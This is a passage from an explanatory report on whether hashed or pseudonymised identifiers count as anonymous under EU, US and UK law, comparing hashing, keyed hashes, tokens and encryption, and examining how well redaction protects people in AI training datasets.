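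The Court accepted the SRB's general point that the same data may be personal for someone who can connect it to people but not for someone who has no realistic way of doing so. But when an organization collects people's data, it must tell them who will receive it. The SRB knew who had written each comment when it collected them, so whether Deloitte could later identify the writers was irrelevant to that duty.

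PPC Land's summary is therefore too broad in claiming that whether information is personal must be assessed from the recipient's perspective. The recipient's position may determine what the recipient has to do, but the sender still has to meet its promises and duties to the people in the file.

When a company processes data on a client's behalf, the EDPB also takes the client's knowledge into account. In the board's example, an online retailer sends excerpts from its customer records to an agency for analysis. The retailer can identify the customers, so the records are personal data for the agency too, even if the agency can't identify anyone itself. If a research institute instead receives patient records from a hospital and decides independently what to do with them, the board would judge the records by what the institute itself could find out.

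The judgment makes part of the 2025 guidelines look incomplete. The EDPB wrote in them that pseudonymised data remains personal even if different parties hold the data and the key, as long as the company or another person could reasonably combine the two. It said little about whether the data might be personal for one holder but not the other. Its next set of guidelines discusses this at length.

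### The 2026 draft on anonymisation

In July 2026 the EDPB published its draft *Guidelines 02/2026* to update the 2014 opinion. Under the draft, data is anonymous for a given holder if it doesn't relate to a person, or if that holder has no means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify the person. The risk of identification must be insignificant in practice, but it need not be zero.

The Court of Justice has defined this test by three obstacles to identifying a person: it may be impossible, it may take a disproportionate amount of time, money and work, or the law may forbid it. None of these is much of an obstacle when the data is a plain hash of an email address. Recovering the address is possible, as the 97% success rate on data brokers' hashes shows, and it isn't expensive. The EDPB generally assumes that people obey the law, but not where there is good evidence that they won't. A contractual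 ban doesn't count as a legal prohibition. It can only support technical protection, because the parties can change or ignore the contract.

A recipient's lack of skill also doesn't make data anonymous. The board describes a company that tests its data before sharing it and finds a technique that would re-identify the people in it. Its business partner couldn't carry out the technique but could easily hire someone who can, so the technique still counts as a means the partner is reasonably likely to use. Datafinder was already selling such a service for hashed email addresses in 2018, at four cents per address.

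The EDPB cautions companies against relying on a recipient's claim that it has no interest in knowing who the customers are, because motives are hard to prove and can change, and someone may also identify a person by accident. Companies should also consider who else might identify people in the data. Depending on the circumstances, this may include dishonest employees, neighbours, journalists, intelligence agencies and criminals. They should also leave a margin of safety, because the EDPB expects AI agents to make re-identification cheaper and quicker in the future.

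For data that is not obviously personal, the draft replaces the three questions from 2014 with three criteria. The last column shows how they apply to a file in which the shop has hashed its customers' email addresses but kept their orders and messages as they were.

| Criterion | The data meets it if | The shop's file |
|---|---|---|
| No Record Isolation | nobody in it has a unique combination of values | fails, because each customer has her own hash and usually her own pattern of orders |
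| No Linkage | nobody can connect a record to other information about the same person | fails if another company has hashed the same addresses in the same way |
| No Inference | nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about a person from it | fails if someone can tell from a message where the customer works |

An inference can be meaningful even if the data contains only totals. In one of the board's examples, a company publishes that it pays its engineers a total of €550,000 a year. An internal report shows that it has six engineers and that the five in one team together earn €480,000. Anyone with both figures can work out that the sixth earns €70,000. By contrast, someone who guesses that Connor likes green because green is a popular colour has learned nothing about Connor from the data.

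Data that meets all three criteria is anonymous. Data that fails one may still be anonymous if the company can show that the failure doesn't lead to anybody's identification. Under the draft, a company doesn't need to apply the criteria to data that is plainly not anonymous. That includes pseudonyms that are easy to reverse engineer, such as the shop's plain hashes.

In one of the European Data Protection Board's more lenient examples, someone uses a dataset to estimate the salaries of a large organisation's employees. One estimate is right, but she can't tell which. The board doesn't count this as identification because she can't rely on any of the results. A hash is different, because someone who guesses the input can confirm the guess by hashing it and checking for a match.

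In the other example, a research institute has deleted its original patient records and holds a table with each patient's sex, year of birth and shortened postcode. The institute assumes the table might leak one day. But to find a particular patient in it, someone would have to know that the patient was included, and the institute considers it extremely unlikely that anyone who knew this would get the table. If the table also had a column of hashed email addresses, anyone with the table and a patient's email address could check whether that patient was included.

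The shop also can't claim its file is anonymous because some customers have unusual addresses that are hard to recover from their hashes. If some people in a dataset are identifiable and the company doesn't separate their records from the rest, the EDPB treats the entire dataset as personal data. By that standard, the brokers' files were entirely personal data, even though about 3% of their hashed addresses weren't recovered.

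The EDPB adopted its January 2025 and July 2026 guidelines as versions for public consultation, so the wording quoted here is not final. Companies that judged a dataset anonymous under the 2014 opinion don't have to repeat the assessment, although the board recommends checking again from time to time.

### The Digital Omnibus

The law behind the guidelines may change as well. In November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. One of them would have rewritten the GDPR's definition of personal data. According to White, data that someone could use to identify an individual would not necessarily have counted as personal. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, says the aim was to take pseudonymised data out of the GDPR so that AI companies could train on it more easily.

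The EDPB and the EDPS objected to the change in a joint opinion. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, who heads the EDPS, said it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". The member states also opposed it. On 21 October 2026, their governments agreed in the Council of the EU on a negotiating position that keeps the present definition and adds rules on pseudonymisation. They want the EDPB to give technical and legal advice so that companies across the EU apply pseudonymisation and anonymisation consistently.

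The Council's text keeps the definition, but it would let a company develop an AI system with personal data on the basis of its "legitimate interest", without asking for consent (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). Many developers already rely on this ground, but its use for training has been legally disputed. If the text becomes law, a developer will have less reason to insist that its hashed data is anonymous, because it could admit that the data is personal and still train on it. The developer would still have to respect people's right to object.

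None of this is law yet. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, according to Rudl. The European Parliament had not adopted its own position when Rijo (2026) reported on the Council's agreement in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. Its members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments on privacy, according to noyb's *Ranking* (2026), and Stroebele Romero (2026) found the political groups still far apart in October, in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027. It cannot begin negotiating a final text with the Council and the Commission until then, and any part of the proposal can still change until the three agree.

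### The United States

The US has no general equivalent of the GDPR, and FTC staff have mostly written about what companies may claim.

In his 2012 post, Felten called the assumption that hashing is enough to make data anonymous "risky at best, and usually wrong", but he added that more advanced uses of hashing could offer some protection in some settings. Peter Swire, a privacy law scholar, suggested in the comments that hashing could protect customers from the many employees who might see a hashed Social Security number without knowing the secret that went into it. Felten agreed that the situation was important but not that hashing was the answer. He wrote under his FTC post that if employees shouldn't see the number, the company shouldn't show it to them, and a hash would only take up space on their screens.

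The FTC staff post *No, hashing still doesn't make your data anonymous* (2024) is stricter, defining data as anonymous only when it can "never be associated back to a person". Read literally, that standard would exclude almost every detailed record about a person, since nobody can promise what someone may find out in future. The EU's test, which allows an insignificant risk of identification, is easier to apply. But the FTC staff were mainly concerned with identifiers that companies use to recognise people over time, and their point about these doesn't depend on how strictly one reads "never". They wrote that the "opacity of an identifier" is no excuse for misusing it, and gave Nomi and BetterHelp as examples. They did not object to hashing as a security measure.

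The US has much more specific rules for health records. A hospital or insurer covered by the health privacy law HIPAA can remove data from the law's protection in two ways. The simpler one, called Safe Harbor, is to delete eighteen kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers, email addresses and any other unique code. The Department of Health and Human Services said in 2012 guidance that a hash made without a secret key counts as such a code, because the recipient might be able to work out the original identifier.

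Safe Harbor also requires removing parts of identifiers, and the department gives a patient's initials and the last four digits of a Social Security number as examples. A hospital may add its own code to recognise a patient's record later, but under Safe Harbor it can't derive the code from information about the patient. It could therefore use a random token but not a hash of the patient's email address.

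The other way is to have a qualified expert determine that the risk of identification is very small. An expert may approve hashes of patients' details only if the hospital computes them with a key and doesn't disclose the key to anyone, including the recipient. The department thus distinguishes between plain and keyed hashes, as the EDPB does. Using a key doesn't guarantee approval, because the expert must also judge the rest of the record.

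HIPAA doesn't apply to online shops or to most companies that build chatbots. Its guidance is still a useful comparison because it directly addresses whether hashed identifiers count as anonymous, which other regulators often assess case by case.

### The United Kingdom

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR when it left the EU. In its March 2025 anonymisation guidance, the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, treats pseudonymised data as personal data for an organisation that can reconnect it to people. The same data may be anonymous for a recipient who can't. The Court of Justice reached much the same view six months later.

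The UK Information Commissioner's Office recommends judging whether people are identifiable by imagining a "motivated intruder", a reasonably competent person who wants to identify someone in the data and uses public sources and ordinary methods of investigation. The intruder needn't be an expert, and a plain hash of a phone number would probably not stop them for long.

UK law also makes it a crime to knowingly or recklessly re-identify people in de-identified personal data without the consent of the organisation responsible, though it allows defences for some purposes. This may deter a company with a reputation to lose, but it will probably matter less to an anonymous criminal in another country.

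### Does anonymity depend on who holds the data?

The Court of Justice, the EDPB and the UK regulator all say that hashed identifiers can count as anonymous. The FTC staff's definition makes no exception that would allow this. The EDPB's 2025 guidelines were closer in wording to the FTC staff's definition than its 2026 draft is.

There is a good argument for deciding separately for each holder whether data is personal. Suppose a hospital replaces its patients' names with random tokens, locks the lookup table away and gives an institute only the tokens and some blood pressure readings. If the readings were personal data for everyone as long as the table existed, the institute would have duties towards patients it couldn't find. It couldn't even tell which record belonged to a patient who asked for a copy. The hospital would also have less to gain from protecting the table.

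Nobody can be sure what a holder of the data knows or will find out. The EDPB concedes that assessing this can be complex, and that a company may wrongly conclude its data is anonymous because it overlooked something the recipient can do. It therefore offers a simpler method, in which a company checks whether anyone at all could identify the people, regardless of who holds the data. A company using this method may protect some data that is legally anonymous, but it is less likely to expose people by mistake.

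If a recipient is reasonably likely to pass a file on and can't rule out that the next holder has the means to identify people, the EDPB regards the file as personal data for both of them. A vendor that can't identify anyone in a file is therefore still subject to the GDPR if it sells the file to a buyer that can.

This dispute makes little difference for plain hashes. Deloitte lacked the SRB's table, but a company that receives plain hashes of email addresses doesn't need one to identify people, so the data would be personal for practically every recipient, even under the most favourable reading of the judgment. Who holds the data matters much more for keyed hashes and tokens, which may be anonymous for a recipient without the key or the table if nothing else in the record identifies the person.

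### Does plain hashing even count as pseudonymisation?

A European company official told Acar and colleagues at Princeton that hashed email addresses were pseudonymous identifiers and complied with regulations. The researchers disagreed. Under the GDPR, a company must separately store and protect the information that connects pseudonymised data to a person. For a plain hash, that information is a list of email addresses or a program that guesses them. Anyone can get these, so the company can't restrict access to them. If the company had encrypted the addresses and stored the key elsewhere, the researchers would have accepted that the result could count as pseudonymised.

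Regulators had been less strict than Acar and colleagues about the word "pseudonymisation". The 2014 opinion listed hashing as a pseudonymisation technique, and AEPD and EDPS described it the same way in the title of their paper, though they left it to each company to show that its hashes were adequate. Even the 2026 draft uses "pseudonym" for a replacement that someone can easily reverse. But in these texts the word refers to the technique, while Acar and colleagues asked whether the result meets the legal definition.

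The EDPB's 2025 guidelines call for a secret that only the company can use, and give a plain SHA-256 hash of a name as an example of what goes wrong without one. A fair exception is an identifier that is nearly impossible to guess, such as a long random account number that only the company knows. In that case, the company's customer list is the additional information needed to identify people, and the company can keep it separately. The exception doesn't cover email addresses or phone numbers, which people give out so that others can reach them.

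The data is personal whichever side is right, so the shop has to comply with the GDPR. But it could lose the credit that the GDPR gives for pseudonymisation. If a thief copied its file of plain email hashes, the shop could hardly tell the regulator that the hashes protected its customers. If it had used a keyed hash and the thief didn't get the key, it would have a better case for not having to alert every customer, though it would still have to check what the thief could learn from the messages.

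## Which replacements resist guessing, and what do they leave exposed?

Anyone can test guesses against a plain hash because the calculation uses no secret. A developer can make each guess slower to test, add a secret that outsiders don't have, or replace the identifier with an unrelated value. The choice determines whether the shop can still match Nora Vale's records and how much a thief learns if the secret leaks.

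| Treatment | Who can test guesses | Do one person's records still match? | What a leaked secret exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash with an open salt for each record | anyone with the file | no | there is no secret |
| Hash with one secret salt | anyone with the salt | yes | every identifier that someone can guess |
| Keyed hash | anyone with the key | yes | every identifier that someone can guess |
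| Slow hash without a secret | anyone with the file, at a higher cost | yes, if all records use the same salt | there is no secret |
| Random token | anyone with the lookup table | yes, if each person keeps one token | every identifier, without guessing |
| Encryption | anyone with the decryption key, who can simply read the identifier | only if the same input always gives the same result | every identifier, without guessing |
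| Shortened hash without a secret | anyone with the file, but many inputs fit each hash | yes, with some false matches | there is no secret |
| Deletion | nobody | no | nothing |

### Open salts and secret salts

Websites that store passwords usually add a different random salt to each one and keep the salt beside the hash. As Ali and Dyo explain, a thief then can't compare one ready-made list of hashed passwords with the whole database. She has to hash her guesses again for every salt.

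An open salt would also make Felten's table of hashed Social Security numbers useless, but searching for one person's number would still take only 1.2 seconds on Marx's hardware. The salt slows only searches for many people, because the thief has to start again for each one, so searching for a million people would take about two weeks.

Email addresses take less time to guess. At the speed and price Acar and colleagues reported in 2018, a rented computer could check 5 billion addresses against a million separately salted MD5 hashes in about three hours, for about $75. A neighbour who already knows Nora's address needs only one guess per record, so he could search a million records for her in about a millisecond.

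Separate salts also give Nora's two messages unrelated hashes, so the engineer would have to match them by testing addresses against each record, just as someone trying to guess her address would.

Using one salt for every record lets records with the same identifier match again. If the salt is public, it blocks only tables built without it, and an attacker can hash the possible identifiers once with the salt and compare the results with every record in the file. Hagen and colleagues considered having messaging apps change a shared salt often. Old tables would lose their value sooner, but phones and servers would have to rehash all their numbers after each change, and guessing would still work.

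A secret salt is in effect a key. Ali and Dyo point out that some phone-tracking companies use the same salt for a whole day, and anyone who obtains it can test guesses against everything the company recorded that day.

### Keyed hashes

HMAC is the standard way to build a keyed hash. It hashes the identifier together with the key, then hashes the result with the key again. This prevents an attack that can work when a developer puts the key in front of the identifier and hashes only once. With SHA-256, someone who has that single hash can compute hashes for certain longer inputs without knowing the key.

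An outsider might try to guess the key instead of the address. A customer who recognises her own orders in the file can hash her address with one key after another until the result matches the hash on those orders. If the key is the shop's name, she'll probably find it.

A long random key rules out guessing. In *MAC address anonymization for crowd counting*, Determe, Azzagnuni and colleagues (2022) calculated that a million graphics cards would need about 1.9 × 10¹⁵ years to try every 128-bit secret. The security researcher Olejnik, in *Pseudonymisation*, gives a 256-bit key as an example of good practice. He adds that even a scheme built on MD5 may remain sound, though he advises against using it.

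If the key leaks, a keyed hash protects people no better than a plain one. Limniotis warns companies not to neglect the key just because nobody can run the hash function backwards.

### Slow hashes

Cryptographers designed bcrypt and Argon2 to make guessing passwords expensive. In benchmarks that Hagen and colleagues cite, a graphics card computed 794.6 million SHA-1 hashes per second, but only 2,900 with bcrypt and 2.6 with Argon2. At those speeds, a full search would take:

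| Candidates | SHA-1 | bcrypt | Argon2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 card numbers that fit a mask | 0.1 milliseconds | 34 seconds | 11 hours |
| 506 million US mobile numbers | 0.6 seconds | 2 days | 6 years |
| 118 billion mobile numbers worldwide | 2.5 minutes | 1.3 years | 1,400 years |

Argon2 makes the search about 300 million times slower, which is about the same slowdown as adding 28 bits of entropy. But the number of candidates stays the same, so a guesser can still speed up the search with more hardware or a better list of candidates. A thousand graphics cards could test every US mobile number in a little over two days, and a neighbour checking a single address would wait less than half a second.

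The shop has to do the slow calculation too. At the same speed, one card would take four and a half days to hash a million customers' addresses with Argon2. A developer can choose a faster setting, but that speeds up guessing just as much.

The EDPB recommends using password-type functions such as Argon2 together with a secret. The slow function matters most if the secret leaks, because it is then the only remaining obstacle to guessing.

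### Tokens, encryption and deletion

Nobody can calculate a random token from an email address, so an outsider can't test guesses. Advances in code-breaking don't change that, so the EDPB considers lookup tables particularly useful when data must stay protected for a long time. But the shop has to store and guard a table with a row for every customer. A thief who gets the table can read every address, including those nobody could have guessed.

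The tokens also have to be unpredictable. If the shop numbered its customers in the order they signed up, someone who knew when Nora joined could narrow down which number was hers.

With encryption, the shop stores one key instead of a table and can still recover every address. Limniotis gives the example of a hospital that shares patient data with researchers and may need to find a patient again if the researchers discover something that needs treatment. If the hospital never needs to do this, the EDPB generally prefers a one-way function, since even someone with the key would have to guess the inputs.

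Some encryption preserves the original format, turning a sixteen-digit card number into another sixteen-digit number, so older software built for card numbers keeps working. Public-key encryption uses one key to encrypt, which anyone may know, and another to decrypt. If an address always gave the same result, anyone could encrypt guesses and compare them. To prevent this, the method adds fresh randomness each time, so Nora's records no longer match even when they contain the same address.

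Deleting an identifier leaves nothing to guess or steal. Where a project doesn't need to follow people over time, the EDPB advises removing long-lasting identifiers, such as a health service number, and replacing only short-lived ones, such as a case number. The shop could delete Nora's email address and give each order a token. The engineer could then link a chat to its order without linking it to everything else Nora has bought.

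### One table, three observers

Suppose the shop prepares a file of four orders by three customers, one of whom uses an email address of sixteen random characters. It could replace the addresses in any of three ways. The hashes here are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Order | Address the shop removed | Plain hash | Keyed hash | Token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine fridge | nora.vale@mail.example | 7c1e | d40b | TR4KVN |
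| Fridge thermometer | nora.vale@mail.example | 7c1e | d40b | TR4KVN |
| Dog clippers | idris.penhale@mail.example | 52fa | 09c7 | HB2WQE |
| Horse wormer | k7w2q9zt4m1xv8bd@mail.example | e836 | 61ad | ZM9JYC |

A thief who steals the plain hashes can find Nora and Idris by trying combinations of names. She probably can't find the third customer unless that address has appeared in a leak. She can't test guesses against the keyed hashes or tokens. But in all three versions, she can see that the same person bought the fridge and the thermometer.

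An employee with the key can test guesses against the keyed hashes just as the thief did against the plain ones. If he also has the shop's customer list, he can hash every address on it and identify all three people. The key doesn't help him with the tokens, but the lookup table would let him reverse them without guessing.

A medicine wholesaler's customer list includes Nora and the person with the random address. If the shop sends it plain hashes, the wholesaler can hash its own list and find them both. If the shop sends keyed hashes or tokens, the wholesaler finds no matches. Under the EDPB's 2026 draft, the data with keyed hashes or tokens may be anonymous for the wholesaler but not for the shop, as long as the orders themselves don't identify anyone.

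If the shop gives the wholesaler the key so it can identify shared customers, the wholesaler can find Nora and the third customer. It can also test Idris's address, or any other address it comes across.

### Limiting what a key can link

If a shop uses one permanent key, a customer has the same hash in all its records. The EDPB considers the risk of identification comparatively high in that case, and wants companies to keep the set of linkable records as small as possible. For example, a company might use different pseudonyms for the same person as an employee and as a customer. A traffic system might give a car a new pseudonym every time it makes contact.

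Suppose the shop uses a new key each month. A thief who steals the March key can then test guesses only against the March records. But if the same 1,000 customers order every month, the year's file will appear to contain 12,000 customers. If Nora complains on 31 March and writes again on 2 April, the engineer can't tell from the hashes that both messages are hers, so he may put one in the training data and the other in the test data.

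The shop could also use a separate key for each project, so nobody could join the chatbot team's file to the marketing team's by comparing hashes. Limniotis describes a more elaborate system for health data that has been used in Parkinson's disease research. An intermediary gives each research team different pseudonyms for the same patients, without seeing the patients' identifiers. If two teams later need to combine their data, someone has to translate one team's pseudonyms into the other's.

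Changing the key doesn't protect a file that the shop has already hashed with a stolen key. The EDPB suggests applying a second keyed function to the old pseudonyms, which the shop can do without recovering the original addresses. Hashes that matched before will still match, but new records have to go through both steps to match the old ones, and any copies of the old file remain exposed.

### Sharing the work between organisations

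Companies that want to link their data can agree on one key. Germany's regional cancer registries have used a common national pseudonym to pool their records. The EDPB generally advises against sharing secrets this way, because a thief has more places to steal the key from, every participant can test guesses against the others' records, and replacing the key becomes harder.

A trusted service could hold the key instead. Each company would send the service only identifiers and temporary record numbers, and get pseudonyms back. To hide the identifiers from the service, the companies can first hash them with a secret of their own.

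In a survey in the journal *Cryptography*, Limniotis compares these methods by whether the company can reverse the result, whether a person always gets the same pseudonym, whether whoever creates the pseudonyms sees the identifiers, and whether one organisation can create them alone. He concludes that no technique suits every purpose. Keyed hashes are fast enough for very large datasets, but people have to trust the company that holds the key.

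An oblivious pseudorandom function requires less trust. One party holds a key and the other holds an address. Together they calculate a keyed hash of the address, which only the second party receives, and neither learns what the other holds.

The shop and the wholesaler could use this to find their shared customers:

1. The shop chooses a key.
2. The wholesaler obtains a keyed hash for each address on its list, with the shop's help but without revealing the addresses.
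3. The shop sends the keyed hashes of its own customers' addresses.
4. The wholesaler looks for hashes that appear in both sets.

The wholesaler still learns that Nora is the shop's customer, because that is the purpose of the exchange. But it can't test Idris's address later without the shop's help. The shop also has to limit how many addresses the wholesaler can submit, or the wholesaler could fill its list with guesses.

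Such protocols can be too demanding for very large services. Hagen and colleagues found that one of the fastest would require each user of a WhatsApp-sized service to first download about 8 gigabytes.

### Counting phones with short-lived secrets

Someone who only wants to count a crowd doesn't need to recognise a phone the next day, so they can destroy the key quickly. Companies have often kept hashes much longer, or disclosed little about what they did. Ali and Dyo describe a trial in which a company called Renew fitted sensors to twelve recycling bins in the City of London. The sensors picked up 106,629 different device addresses on one July day. Renew called its data anonymised, but the City of London Corporation asked it to stop in August 2013.

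Demir and colleagues, who studied the shop-tracking companies, proposed repeatedly replacing the key with its own hash and discarding the old key, so that a thief who stole the current key couldn't work out the earlier ones. Ali and Dyo object that an intruder on the server could still take the key the system depends on. They add that finding a phone's earlier records becomes slower because the computer has to go through them one by one.

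Determe and colleagues' system for counting people at events changes the secret every minute. Half of the secret is a random 128-bit value from a central server, which prepares twenty minutes' worth of values at a time. The other half is a fixed 128-bit value that only the sensors hold. The server and the sensors delete each minute's value once it has expired.

During one minute, a phone has the same hash at every sensor, so the server doesn't count it twice if two sensors pick it up. In the next minute it has a new hash. The researchers estimate that slight differences between the sensors' clocks cause mismatches only 0.033% of the time. They ruled out bcrypt and Argon2 because the sensors would need too much computing power.

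Someone who steals old records from the server can't test guesses without the deleted secrets. An intruder on a sensor is harder to stop, because the sensor needs both halves of the secret to work and receives the phones' addresses before hashing them. The people in the crowd also can't check that the organiser deletes anything.

A secret that changes every minute is enough to estimate a crowd's size, but not to track how people move through a railway station. When Transport for London announced in 2019 that it would study passengers' routes using salted hashes of device addresses, privacy advocates objected that it would still have to recognise the same phone in different places. If the secret lasts for the whole journey, the operator can do this, and so can anyone who gets hold of the data.

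Ali and Dyo proposed shortening the hashes so that several addresses share each one. They combined this with a slow hash function and a secret salt. If a dataset has m phones and there are n possible hashes, the chance that a given phone shares its hash with another is:

p = 1 − (1 − 1/n)ᵐ⁻¹

With 10,000 phones and a 20-bit hash, which has about a million possible values, each phone has about a 1% chance of sharing its hash with another. The researchers got the same result when they hashed randomly generated addresses. They consider 1% acceptable for studying traffic, because a few false matches don't change the overall pattern.

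If the secret leaks, a guesser who tries all 410 billion possible device addresses will find about 390,000 that fit each hash. The guesser can't tell which one is right, so the method keeps strangers from being named through their hashes. But 99% of the phones have a hash that no other phone in the dataset shares, and anyone with the file can follow those phones from place to place. Someone who also has the secret and knows Nora's device address can check whether her phone is in the file. If it isn't, her address would still match a hash there by chance about once in a hundred times.

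A shorter hash would make such a check less reliable, but would also spoil more of the traffic data. Keeping the 20-bit hashes for longer has the same two effects. With 360,000 phones in a day, 29% would share a hash.

### When a keyed hash is a sound safeguard

A keyed hash suits the shop if it needs to match records and can keep the key away from the people who work with those records. A computer should generate the key at random, with at least 128 bits. Olejnik says common mistakes include storing the key beside the data and writing it into a program's code, and warns against putting keys on GitHub, a site where developers share code.

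Limniotis and the EDPB both recommend special hardware that hashes identifiers without releasing the key. An employee who can send it unlimited addresses can still build a lookup table from the hashes it returns, so the shop should restrict who can use the hardware, limit the number of requests and log them. At a limit of ten requests per second, trying every US mobile number would take more than a year and a half. Checking a single known number takes only one request, so the shop has to rely on the access rules to stop that and the log to reveal it.

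The shop can guard against one dishonest administrator by splitting the key so that several people have to cooperate to use it. Limniotis illustrates this with the secret number 790 and the formula 790 + 123x + 456x², subtracting 2,089 from each result until it is below 2,089. Setting x to 1, 2, 3 and 4 gives four people the shares 1,369, 771, 1,085 and 222. Any three of them can recover the secret together, but two can't. The first three, for example, calculate 3 × 1,369 − 3 × 771 + 1,085 = 2,879, then subtract 2,089 to get 790. A real key would need much larger numbers.

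The shop should also use each key only for the records it needs to match, and never send the key with the file. Even then, the keyed hash doesn't hide how often Nora appears in the file or what she wrote in the chat.

Once the engineer has matched the chats to the orders, the shop can destroy the key if it no longer needs to find customers' chats by their addresses.

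## Does replacing identifiers in training data protect the people in it?

Most training data is running text, with identifiers in the middle of sentences. If the data includes a message from Nora Vale, redaction can keep a model from learning her phone number, provided the software finds it. But redaction often fails to hide who she is, because the rest of the message still describes her.

### Finding the identifiers

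Redaction software can use patterns to find identifiers with a fixed format. An email address has an @ sign followed by a domain, and most card numbers have sixteen digits that pass the Luhn check.

Names have no fixed format. "Vale" can be a surname or a valley, and only the rest of the sentence shows which. Developers therefore use trained recognisers, models that have learned from labelled examples to pick out names, places and organisations. Presidio, a free tool from Microsoft, combines pattern matching with a recogniser. A large language model can also do this if told what to remove, but it needs more computing power.

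Even Presidio can be too slow for very large datasets. *Dolma* (2024), which describes an open collection of training text, reports using patterns alone for this reason, accepting some loss of accuracy in exchange for speed.

### One sentence, five replacements

Suppose Nora writes, "I'm the only vet on the island, so email nora.vale@mail.example about the fridge." The engineer could replace the address in five ways. The hash is again made up and shortened.

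| Replacement | What stands in place of the address | What it keeps for training | What it leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | nothing | a sentence with a gap | nothing about the address |
| Generic placeholder | EMAIL | the fact that an address belongs there | that Nora gave an address |
| Invented value | ada.finch@mail.example | a normal sentence | nothing about Nora's address |
| Consistent pseudonym | CUSTOMER17 | which messages mention the same address | all of Nora's messages, once someone recognises one |
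| Plain hash | 7c1e | which messages mention the same address | the same, and anyone can check a guess at the address |

All five leave "the only vet on the island" in the sentence.

Developers disagree about how much the choice matters for training. *Common Corpus* (2025), which describes a large collection of openly licensed text, warns that deleting personal details or using placeholders changes the text so much that a model may later handle real ones poorly. Its developers therefore replaced personal details with invented but realistic values. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing training data, also uses such values because placeholders for names made automatically generated questions and answers worse.

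Dolma's developers, however, compared deletion with placeholders and found no effect on the model's performance. They had expected this because the replacements affected only 0.02% of documents. The result may not apply to the shop's support chats, where almost every customer gives an address or a phone number.

An invented address can also belong to a real stranger. *GlotCC* (2024), a web dataset for minority languages, avoids this by replacing email addresses with one of two fixed addresses at example.com, a domain reserved for examples. It replaces IP addresses with one of six that did not respond when its developers built the dataset.

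Consistent pseudonyms are safer if they last for only one conversation. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) replaced each username in programming discussions with a numbered label and restarted the numbering for each discussion. A model can then follow who answers whom, but the labels don't link one person's discussions to each other. CuratorKIT also starts a new list of invented values for each training example.

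### What dataset developers look for

Four other releases from 2025 also document their methods: *Olmo 3* (a language model from the Allen Institute for AI), *The German Commons* (a collection of German text), *Apertus* (a Swiss language model), and *The Common Pile v0.1* (a collection of openly licensed text). The table compares them with Common Corpus.

| Dataset | What the developers look for | How they find it | What they do with it |
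|---|---|---|---|
| *Olmo 3*, academic PDFs | government IDs, logins and private details tied to a person | language models | remove the whole document |
| *The German Commons* | email, IP and web addresses; phone, card and bank account numbers | patterns and Presidio | insert generic values |
| *Apertus* | email and IP addresses, bank account numbers | patterns | insert placeholders |
| *Common Corpus* | email, IP and web addresses; phone and bank account numbers | Presidio and extra patterns | insert invented values |
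| *The Common Pile v0.1* | email and IP addresses, phone numbers | patterns | insert placeholders |

None of the four datasets that replace identifiers lists people's names among those it replaces. A model can't learn history or literature from text without names, which is a practical reason to leave them in. But Nora's name would then stay in her message even if the software replaced her address.

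Olmo 3's developers found that they had to consider each document's type. A conference paper and a bank statement may both contain someone's name and employer, but only the paper's author meant to publish them. One language model therefore checked the first page for sensitive details, and a smaller one identified the type of document from the first 5,000 characters. The developers then removed documents that contained personal details and were not meant for the public, which eliminated 4.9% of 156 million PDFs.

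None of the five datasets replaces identifiers with hashes. Olmo 3's developers do use hashes, but to find duplicate documents.

*Wiki-Talkie* (2026), a dataset of Wikipedia discussions for testing how well AI agents imitate particular participants, replaces usernames with a keyed hash, both in the metadata and where editors mention each other in comments. A generic placeholder would not have worked because the test depends on recognising the same participant throughout. *BluePrint* (2025), a dataset of posts from the social network Bluesky, replaces every username in the text with the same placeholder, so all mentions look alike.

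### How much the software misses

Common Corpus reports one of the few detection rates for a released dataset. With its standard settings, Presidio recognised only 55–60% of the texts that contained phone numbers, because people write phone numbers in so many formats. Extra patterns raised this to 85%, but Presidio still missed about one in seven.

Presidio did much worse on screenshots of web pages. According to *WebPII* (2026), Presidio found only 25–28% of the personal details in text extracted by optical character recognition (OCR) software, and fewer than half of its detections were correct. The OCR software may have caused some of the errors, although switching to a better OCR program made little difference.

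Developers can't simply make the patterns broader, because false matches damage the data. A long number in a formula or a program can look like a phone number. Apertus's developers therefore left mathematical and programming data unredacted, and GlotCC's developers left phone numbers in all their text.

Even a low miss rate adds up over a long conversation. If the software misses a share m of identifiers and a text contains n of them, the chance that at least one gets through is:

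1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

*RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often tools miss identifiers in invented texts. When each text contained one identifier, the best tool tested, the language model GPT-4.1, missed 1% of them, and the worst, which swaps words for similar ones, missed 33%. If each miss were independent of the others, at least one identifier would get through in about 5% of texts with five using GPT-4.1, and in 86% using the worst tool. For the worst tool, the researchers measured 94%.

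### An audit of CommonPool

In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), Hong, Hutson and colleagues looked for personal details in DataComp CommonPool, a public training dataset of 12.8 billion captioned web images. In April 2025 they downloaded a random thousandth of it. They extracted the text from the images and used Presidio to flag possible identifiers in that text and the captions. They then checked relevant samples by hand, because Presidio misclassified random strings of digits as ID and account numbers.

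They found credit cards, driving licences, passports and US Social Security numbers. Their search for résumés returned 3,634 images, of which 805 showed a legible résumé that wasn't an obvious fake. For 168 of these, they found a person online who matched the résumé in at least three details, such as job title, city and university. From this they estimated that the full dataset contains between 136,000 and 200,000 such résumés. Some résumés in the sample disclosed a disability or the birth dates of the applicant's children.

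The audit is strong evidence that web data contains such documents, but weaker evidence of how often redaction fails. CommonPool's creators blurred faces and let people opt out, but Hong and colleagues describe no redaction of the text. The blurring is a fairer test of detection, because the face detector found about 90% of faces in the creators' own evaluation, yet Hong and colleagues estimate that it missed real human faces in at least 100 million images.

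An earlier audit, *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), used patterns to count identifiers in ten text datasets. It counted 70.2 million phone numbers in one of them, RedPajama, and 4.3 million email addresses in The Stack, a collection of computer code. Some of these will be false matches, since the patterns were more than 80% precise for phone numbers in only five of the ten datasets.

### When a hash gets into the model

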